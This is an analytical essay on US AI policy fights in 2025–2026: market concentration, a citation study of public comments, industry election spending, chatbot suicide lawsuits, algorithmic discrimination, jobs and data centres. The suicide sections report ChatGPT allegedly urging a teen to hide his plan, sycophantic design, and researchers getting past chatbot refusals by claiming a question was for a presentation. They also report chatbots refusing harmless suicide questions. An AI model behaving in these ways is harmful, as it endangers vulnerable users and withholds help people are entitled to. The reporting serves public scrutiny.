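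Despite its name, the document was closer to a declaration than a plan, since it listed four aims (public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security) and left the policies to the members. This let unions, climate campaigners and child safety groups sign the same text, but it also gave Congress nothing to vote on. The coalition's most distinctive demand was that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and affected communities should drive decisions about where AI is used, including decisions never to use some of it. Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, objected to patients being "guinea pigs" for untested systems.

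Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run AI Now, said that technology companies had in effect written the White House's plan to promote AI that is "used on us, not by us". They argue more broadly that without rules, AI gives a few companies economic power, which the companies then turn into political power.

Anthropic predicted in its submission that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Very few companies can pay for that, so everyone else rents models or computing power from them. Leaving is expensive for a school or start-up that has built its work around a rented model, so the owner can raise the price or favour its own products. The profits pay for lobbyists, campaign donations and academic research. Regulators with too few experts come to rely on the companies to tell them what is feasible. The resulting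 weak rules let the companies buy rivals or tie them into partnerships, which concentrates the market further.

The first step is hard to dispute. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, likewise described the global AI market as "highly concentrated". Whether the later steps hold varies by case. Customers who can easily switch between competing models, for example, don't depend much on any one of them.

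Regulation can also concentrate a market, as Gary Marcus warned the Senate in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz asked for rules that don't make it harder for "Little Tech" to compete. AI Now's argument therefore supports some rules much better than others. Open Markets asked for close scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, regulation of cloud computing as a public utility, and publicly owned computing capacity. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked the administration to settle antitrust cases against major AI investors and to loosen the requirement to notify the government before a merger. Mistral, a French developer, wanted antitrust enforcement to continue.

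The companies' main answer is that open models spread power. Mark Zuckerberg argued in an August 2026 essay that such models would help prevent "government tyranny" over AI and make superintelligence available to everyone, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published the same month said open models would encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. OpenAI's submission said the cost of a given level of capability drops about tenfold every year. It also listed preventing governments from using AI to amass power among its principles.

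A hospital with its own copy of an open model does not have to worry that the developer will withdraw it or raise the price. But the copy does not let the hospital train the next model, and the developer still decides whether to publish that one. Falling prices help customers in the same limited way. The worry about government power is reasonable, particularly after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026. But it is little reason to relax about corporate power, since a government that wants to control AI would find a handful of companies easier to deal with than hundreds.

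### Who cites evidence

AI Now argues, in part, that companies dominate regulators through information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study from November, tested a version of this claim by counting the sources people cite when they write to federal agencies about AI.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found 208 possible dockets (files of public comments on an agency's question or proposed rule). They kept the 40 that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These came from ten agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers then removed 10,452 attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and some other material. That left 2,664 comments, so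 the study covers detailed submissions and provides little information about the wider public.

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted citations from links, footnotes and reference lists. In 101 documents that the researchers had marked by hand, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on the format, and about four in five of those it extracted were correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, mostly with fixed rules and database searches. For 2,714 hard cases, they had another model, Claude Opus 5, look up the source on the web. They accepted only the answers it marked as high-confidence, about half of them, and classified the rest themselves. In a check of 623 accepted answers, 620 were right.

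They then compared six kinds of commenter using a statistical model that accounts for comment length, differences between dockets and organisations that comment repeatedly. The table shows how many citations four of these kinds made for every citation by a business, in comments of equal length.

| Kind of source | Civil society groups | Universities | Trade associations and coalitions | Individuals |
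|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 2.55 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 0.46 |
| Research articles | 3.39 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.61 |
| Government documents | 2.04 | 1.59 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| Legal sources | 2.20 | 1.19 | 3.33 | 0.48 |
| All sources | 2.32 | 2.40 | 1.67 | 0.62 |

The model estimates about four citations for a business comment of typical length, which implies about nine for a civil society group. The paper's text gives a range of 2.04 to 3.47 times as many citations for civil society groups as for businesses, depending on the type of source, but the highest ratio in its detailed results is the 3.39 shown here, a difference too small to matter. Universities clearly cite more research than businesses do, but their ratios for the other three kinds of source are too uncertain to show a difference. The same is true of the trade associations' ratio for research.

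Tran and colleagues found little evidence that companies use public comments to swamp regulators with technical information. They suggest that individual companies may rely on informal sources and their own standing, and leave the legal arguments to their trade associations. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan fits this description of individual companies, since it gives no source for its figure on falling prices.

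More than half of the 779 organisations in this part of the study cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them made 55 percent of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. According to the paper's discussion, business commenters most often refer to their own research, but the paper's figures contradict this. Universities had written 40 percent of the research articles they cited, while businesses had written 16 percent of theirs. Businesses stood out in that nearly two thirds of the research they cited from their own staff had not yet passed peer review. Across all research citations, the share was 42 percent, with no reliable difference between kinds of commenter.

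The researchers go further than their data when they call civil society groups "honest brokers", experts who widen the choices open to policymakers, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. The study did not record which policies a comment supported, and a comment can cite fifty sources that all point to the same conclusion. At least one civil society group, Public Citizen, is itself an advocate.

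Citation counts also don't measure whether a source is accurate or supports the sentence that cites it. A company may know more than anyone else about its own model and have nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the counts don't measure influence either. They mention earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Civil society groups may well provide more evidence and still fail to influence the final rules, especially when companies can also make their case in private meetings.

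### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It is built around a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the network was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and reward those who might be friendly.

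Leading the Future has an arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network's biggest named donors were OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

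Public First started a few months later to counter it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it appears to, because a gift that pays for the non-profit's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

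The table gives the post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
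| On Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York state assemblyman and a lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. His defeat became the standard example of how the industry's money could influence an election, although the side that wanted regulation had spent almost twice as much on the race as the industry had.

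The victory lost Leading the Future support from two donors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The network then became much more careful. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election while reporting $34 million in the bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge calculated that contested general election races had received 5 percent of the two networks' combined direct spending.

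Because of this caution, many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so the win rates in the table are nearly meaningless. The network did worse when it took risks. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; NDTV Profit puts the spending at $4.1 million). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

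Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, exaggerated when he called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won almost everywhere in November, and several Republicans whom Public First had supported also lost, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* notes. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but HR NEWS points out that voters did not yet rank AI among the issues that decided their votes. The clearest gain for supporters of regulation is that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, will sit in the next House.

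Leading the Future's money did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". But the network doesn't need majority support to block or weaken a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so a well-funded opponent needs only to keep 41 senators from voting for a bill, or persuade a few of them to insist on a weaker one.

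The two networks' similar totals also make the two sides look more evenly matched than they were. Miller and colleagues count $116 million in total election contributions from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly to Republicans, and $50 million from the Brockmans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Much of this money had little to do with AI law, but it bought the donors more attention from politicians than any non-profit can get.

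### Subpoenas and donors

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits to find out who was funding its critics. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI issued the subpoenas through its legal fight with Musk, who had sued over its plan to become a for-profit company. In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including any with California legislators. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked which journalists and congressional offices he had spoken to about its restructuring.

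Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and that the company had reason to ask who funded such groups and whether Musk was involved. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk's foundation had been a large donor to the Future of Life Institute. But Calvin and Johnston both denied that Musk was behind their groups, and OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without demanding a list of journalists. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate people working on SB 53. Whatever OpenAI intended, the time and legal fees needed to answer a subpoena are a burden for a small organisation, though a large company would barely notice them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the demands.

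The industry's political money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

Conservatives have charged that effective altruists and their money are secretly behind much of the campaign for AI rules. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its donors consider AI a leading danger. The main target has been Humans First, which asked Trump in a May 2026 letter to require government approval of powerful models before release. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces early funding to Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

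In March 2026 Humans First brought Trump supporters and left-wing organisers together at a meeting in a New York church hall. A month later it became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, an organiser of Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. Jordan Schachtel, publisher of the newsletter The Dossier, described the change as a rebranding. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group, claimed that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years and hired Republican lobbyists as "cover". That total includes grants to non-profits and left-of-centre political causes, so it does not measure spending on AI policy.

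Kremer answered that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she told the Washington Examiner. She said that stories about chatbots manipulating children had drawn her to the issue, and that many of the people attacking her had themselves taken money from AI companies.

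The account of the group's origins is true, and its supporters are entitled to know it, but it is weak evidence that donors control the group now. Kremer's years of work for Trump also make her an unlikely front for progressive philanthropists. She could largely settle the question by publishing a list of the group's current donors, and the non-profit arms of both election networks could do the same.

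## Harms to children, workers, minorities and communities: the warnings of 2025 and 2026

The stories about chatbots and children that drew Amy Kremer to AI policy have also moved state governments more than almost any other warning about AI. By mid-October 2026, nine states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Civil rights groups, unions and people living near data centres have described other harms they say have already begun. California's frontier law would not count any of these harms as catastrophic, and much of the software involved is far weaker than a frontier model.

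### Chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a California teenager, first used ChatGPT for help with homework. In December 2024 he told it that he was thinking about suicide, and he died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that Adam had mentioned suicide 213 times, that ChatGPT had mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, Fortune (2025) reported. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources, but often did not. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find signs of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to hide them. The Florida Attorney General (2026) quotes this exchange in the state's own suit.

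The families, and the child safety groups that support them, blame the product's design more than any single answer. They say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people talking, so it may repeat a user's despair in warmer words. Since 2024 a memory feature has carried personal details from one conversation to the next, which makes the chatbot feel more like a friend. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards became "less reliable" in long conversations, according to The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. The safeguards therefore give the least protection to users such as a lonely teenager who talks to the chatbot for months.

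In February 2026 a San Francisco court took charge of twelve suits against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors, so the litigation is only partly about child safety. Four of the suits accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It will be hard to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because it had trained its chatbot to recommend crisis lines. The claims that the product was defective or that OpenAI was careless look more promising.

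No court had settled those claims by late 2026. In April a federal judge let a lawsuit proceed in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge ruled on whether a parallel state case should displace the federal one, not on whether a chatbot can be a defective product.

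OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the parents had quoted selectively from his chats. It also blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

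His earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious difficulty for the family's case, and for the wider claim that chatbots cause suicides. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a 2023 federal survey in which one in five American high-school students said they had considered attempting suicide, and a finding that 64 percent of teenagers have used a chatbot. Even if chatbots had no effect, some teenagers who die by suicide would have talked to one first.

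The other two defences are weaker. The number of referrals is weak evidence that they helped. In one study of adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, none reported using a crisis line, despite the chatbots' referrals. And if OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, the company will struggle to argue that his use of the product was unforeseeable.

In October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, sued OpenAI. He had died in April, seven months after the company introduced parental controls. His parents say he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT for three years without trouble, until three months of conversations about philosophy moved from Stoicism to nihilism. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that it alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of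 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI has yet to test the family's account in court. If the account is right, OpenAI could not use the defence that worked best against the Raines' claims.

### What researchers know about the risk

Zuromski, Meagher and two colleagues at Crisis Text Line, a service that connects people in distress with human counsellors, reviewed the research in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026). They concluded that nobody knows how chatbots affect suicide risk among young people. In most studies, researchers write a single message, send it to a chatbot and grade the reply. No study had followed teenagers over time or examined their real conversations with chatbots.

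When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, 44 percent of a chatbot's replies contained harmful content. If the chatbot refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the question was for a presentation or a friend. Newer models do much better when a teenager says outright that they want to die, but they still miss hints spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk about it.

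Some chatbots make the opposite mistake and refuse to discuss suicide at all, even when the question is harmless. In one study, only 4 percent of answers included evidence-based advice on preventing suicide. Four in ten teenagers with recent major depression get no mental health care, so a chatbot that refuses to answer may be withholding the only help someone has asked for. A rule that judges chatbots only by what they refuse to say would make this problem worse.

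In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. The figure gives only a rough sense of scale because it relies on the teenagers' memories and their own understanding of "encouraged", rather than on their chat logs.

A team led by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found a problem that has had much less attention. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk. They put each one 100 times to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, first through the public chatbot and then through the channel that outside developers use to build their own products, and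 collected 30,000 answers.

| Risk of the question | Answered directly by the public chatbot | Answered directly through the developers' channel |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |

Direct answers are not always harmful, since they include telling a suicidal person to call a crisis line, but at the highest level of risk the clinicians were worried about them. Much of the protection evidently comes from filters and instructions that companies add to their own chatbots. A teenager who confides in a video game character may have none of that protection unless the game's maker has added its own. The study used single questions, so it did not test months-long conversations like those in the lawsuits.

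### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. Their attorneys general come from both parties. Kris Kobach of Kansas said they would not "hold our breath" for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

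The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. A state that sues for deception has to show that OpenAI misled the public about the product's safety. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT killed anyone, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. Florida's evidence includes advertisements that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers by default. The states also allege a public nuisance, an old claim against conduct that endangers the community, and they want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also asked the courts to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves.

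Florida's complaint mixes strong and weak material. The state cites the tests on simulated teenagers, which are relevant, and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, though lonely people may just talk to chatbots more. Florida also claims, wrongly, that every investigation of teenagers' use of ChatGPT reaches the same damning result. Zuromski and colleagues cite tests in which most chatbots offered crisis resources to simulated teenagers. Finally, the state blames ChatGPT for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University because the gunman had asked it questions beforehand. Some of those questions had innocent uses, so the state will have to show that the conversation as a whole should have raised an alarm.

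OpenAI replied to the eight states that "no system is perfect" and said it would keep improving its protections and work with states on industry-wide policy, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

OpenAI's main piece of evidence is a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August, before the eight states sued. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company moves users into this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. ChatGPT is then supposed to avoid romantic language, discourage emotional dependence and suggest breaks. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can set quiet hours, and they get an alert in "limited high-risk situations".

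These are improvements on what Adam Raine used, but they depend on the software guessing a user's age correctly and on parents linking an account that their child may not want linked. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that the states' allegations may concern incidents before August. If so, the improvements would do little to protect OpenAI from penalties for past conduct, but they could weaken the case for a court order governing its future conduct.

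### The ballot initiative

The child safety groups had already fought OpenAI, and one another, over a law. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the bots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, then planned a ballot initiative with stricter rules. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI prepared a rival initiative that largely repeated existing law, and each side included a clause under which the measure with more votes would prevail.

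On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Companies would have had to check users' ages, prevent emotional manipulation of children, stop aiming advertising at them and submit to independent safety audits. The state attorney general would have enforced the rules. Common Sense Media stressed that it had written the measure itself (Common Sense Media (2026)). The deal spared it a campaign against a very rich opponent.

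Other groups strongly opposed the initiative. On 12 February Encode and Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, welcomed the news that OpenAI would not go ahead with it (Fairplay (2026)). In March, however, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC wrote to OpenAI to demand that it withdraw the initiative fully. The coalition argued that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that a company facing at least seven such suits should not write the rules (EPIC (2026)). It also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so that is roughly one user in 900. The figure measures how many people need help and does not show how many ChatGPT harmed.

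The strongest objection was about lawsuits, because a bereaved family has more reason to pursue its case than an attorney general with many other things to enforce. The measure would also have amended the state constitution, which legislators cannot normally change without voter approval, so any weakness in it might have lasted a long time.

The legislature eventually passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess the risks, and to tell parents in certain cases when a child has threatened self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that the state calls it the first American law to require independent child safety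 audits. OpenAI supported it. The ballot measure had also included the audits, so Common Sense Media's bargain may have shown which terms the company would accept.

These harms are partly the work of frontier AI. The coordinated suits concern GPT-4o, a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2024, and its fluency made the attachment possible. But Zuromski and colleagues found that companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika handle a crisis worse than the leading companies' general-purpose chatbots do, and a 14-year-old died in 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot. Companies choose whether to give a product an agreeable manner, a long memory and an alarm. A company could make the same choices with a much weaker model, which would not be covered by a law that starts at 10^26 operations.

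### Discrimination without intent

On 16 July 2026 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wrote to a commission of House Democrats that was preparing AI legislation. Another 29 groups signed, including the AFL-CIO, UnidosUS, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) asks for compulsory bias tests and independent audits of systems used in housing, hiring, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits. The groups also wrote that people should be able to sue and that Congress should leave state laws alone.

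The groups list several ways a program can discriminate even if nobody programmed it to. A hiring program that learns from a company's past choices will favour people who resemble past employees, so if those employees were mostly white, the people it recommends will be too. A program that values homes may learn from prices lowered by redlining, the old practice of denying loans to Black neighbourhoods. A policing program can generate the data used to justify its recommendations. When it sends officers to a district, they record more crime because they are there, and those records lead the program to send more officers.

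Their most important demand concerns *disparate impact*, the legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever its purpose. Suppose 1,000 white and 400 Black people apply for jobs at a company, and the software that picks whom to interview marks down anyone with a gap in employment.

| Version of the software | White applicants chosen | Black applicants chosen | Black rate divided by white rate |
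|---|---|---|---|
| Marks down employment gaps | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Ignores employment gaps | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.89 |

Federal agencies have long taken a ratio below 0.80 as a rough sign of disparate impact. The first version's ratio is well below that, and with 1,400 applicants the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If the software had selected Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, it would have picked 120 of them, 48 more than it did.

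The company can still defend itself by arguing that an unbroken record predicts good work in this job. Even if it shows this, the applicants can win by pointing to another method that serves the company about as well and excludes fewer of them. The second version may be such a method. If the applicants had to prove intent, they would probably lose at the start, because nobody at the company had thought about race.

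The groups argue that a rule based on intent would also reward ignorance, because no one could show that a company knew its software discriminated if the company never tested it. This is persuasive, but disparate impact liability can discourage testing too, since a company that finds a ratio of 0.60 has created evidence for the people who may sue it. That is a good reason to make the tests compulsory, as the groups ask, instead of relying on liability alone.

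In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give up most enforcement based on disparate impact, arguing that it pushes employers to hire by race. The Education Department has since repealed its own disparate impact rule for schools without asking for public comment, according to *McClellan Letter to the Office of Civil Rights* (McClellan, 2026). The repeal matters a great deal because private citizens have been unable to bring such cases under the statute concerned since 2001. But the July letter goes too far when it suggests that the administration could force all victims to prove intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so job applicants can still bring those cases themselves even if the administration stops bringing them on their behalf.

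The letter does not show how common the problem is. It mentions software that recommended turning away qualified Black and Latino renters, and programs that wrongly cut off benefits for people with disabilities. Neither example shows whether the software was worse than the landlords and officials it replaced, who discriminate too. Software does allow a cleaner test, because a tester can submit the same application twice with only the name changed. The groups also cite a poll they commissioned, in which 75 percent of Americans wanted companies to prove that their systems do not discriminate in decisions on jobs, loans and housing. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) found majorities in both parties. Such a poll is useful to legislators but is not evidence of whether the software discriminates.

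The companies have mostly responded by arguing about who should be liable. The groups want both the developer of a system and the business that uses it to be liable. Google told the White House in 2025 that developers should not be held responsible for what their customers do with a model, and xAI challenged Colorado's law on AI discrimination in court. Google's position has some merit when an employer has set the system's criteria, but much less when the employer bought a finished product and cannot see how it works.

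The AI Civil Rights Act, which Democrats in Congress introduced in December 2025, would cover both. According to LegisLetter's summary, *H.R. 6356*, it would forbid developers and users to let an algorithm cause a disparate impact in decisions that materially affect people's lives. It has not passed. In The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), the group and its allies called the committee's August 2026 session on several technology bills a missed opportunity.

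Very few of these warnings are about frontier models. A program that screens tenants, for example, may need less computing power than a phone has. But the warnings do apply to frontier models when employers ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. A bias in a model that thousands of employers use could keep the same people from getting a job nearly everywhere they apply, rather than at just one company.

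### Entry-level work

In the spring of 2026, more than 40 organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led them with three partners, including the AFL-CIO's technology institute. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the signatories, including the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America West and a late addition, the Future of Life Institute. Critics had complained in 2023 that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter ignored the exploitation of workers, so its support for this appeal suggests that the two camps have moved closer together.

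The groups worry about job losses and about how employers use AI on the workers they keep. They wrote that employers have for years used automated systems in ways that hurt workers, and that AI makes this easier to do on a large scale. It can increase surveillance and discrimination, and workers have little power to refuse because the labour market favours employers. The groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed, but they did not say what it should contain, beyond praising existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labour market data. Their figures come from opinion polls, and they gave none for jobs.

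The evidence on jobs that others published in 2026 is mixed and mostly concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring in Canada, where youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

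The Stanford and French findings could both result from employers not replacing people who leave, which is the cheapest response when they expect to need fewer staff. Total employment would hardly change, and the loss would fall on people who were about to start work. The fall in Canadian jobs that AI barely touches must have another cause, which may also have affected exposed jobs. Interest rates are an obvious candidate, since they rose in all three places in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. "Exposure" is also a judgement about which tasks AI could do, so a firm in an exposed trade may not use AI at all.

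The Leadership Conference relied on weaker evidence when it wrote in July that AI is now the leading reason companies give for cutting jobs. Those stated reasons may be unreliable, because investors would rather hear that a company is replacing staff with AI than that it hired too many people or lost customers. The coalition also predicted that automation would harm communities of colour most, because their members more often hold the jobs at risk. The 2026 studies of young workers do not establish whether that prediction is correct.

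Executives of frontier companies have made bolder predictions than the unions have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Like the layoffs, this prediction also serves as advertising for AI. If AI caused the Stanford gap, the gap is a sizeable step toward the losses Amodei described, but still well short of them.

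The possible loss of entry-level jobs is closely tied to frontier models, since general-purpose models have improved fastest in the occupations at issue, such as programming. Surveillance and automated discipline are not closely tied to them, since software could time a warehouse worker's breaks long before ChatGPT. Better frontier models could make the job losses much worse within a year. Addressing surveillance and automated discipline requires an ordinary labour law, which would have been just as useful in 2015.

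### Data centres and their neighbours

According to Florida's complaint, data centre construction in the United States had overtaken office construction by 2026. On 8 December 2025 more than 230 groups, led by the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. They objected to higher electricity bills, the use of scarce water and pollution from the power plants that supply the centres.

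The broadest objection is to data centres' use of electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that their worldwide consumption would roughly double between 2025 and 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

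Households can pay for this in two ways. A utility may build lines and power stations for a data centre and spread the cost over all its customers. Demand may also grow faster than supply, which raises the price for everyone. The second has already happened in PJM, which runs the grid serving 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when needed. For the year from June 2025 these payments came to $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centres, including some not yet built.

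The Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew, because more customers were sharing the fixed cost of the grid. A data centre's effect on its neighbours' bills therefore depends largely on whether the grid has spare capacity. The International Energy Agency says planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grid can support, so the 2019 to 2024 trend is probably a poor guide to future prices there.

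The concern about water is weaker for the country as a whole but can be serious locally. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water. The Berkeley report estimated that this used about 66 billion litres in 2023, or about 200 litres per American for the year, which is less than a typical person uses at home in one day. The power stations that supplied the electricity used about twelve times as much. But a data centre draws its water from one river or aquifer, and in a dry county it may compete with farms and homes for that water.

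The most often cited pollution case is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, powered its data centre with gas turbines that had no air permits. Such turbines emit formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood long exposed to industrial pollution. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the NAACP, announced that it intended to sue. The company said that temporary turbines needed no permit, and in July the county issued a permit for 15 of the turbines. Air tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. The lack of permits is therefore much better documented than any damage to health.

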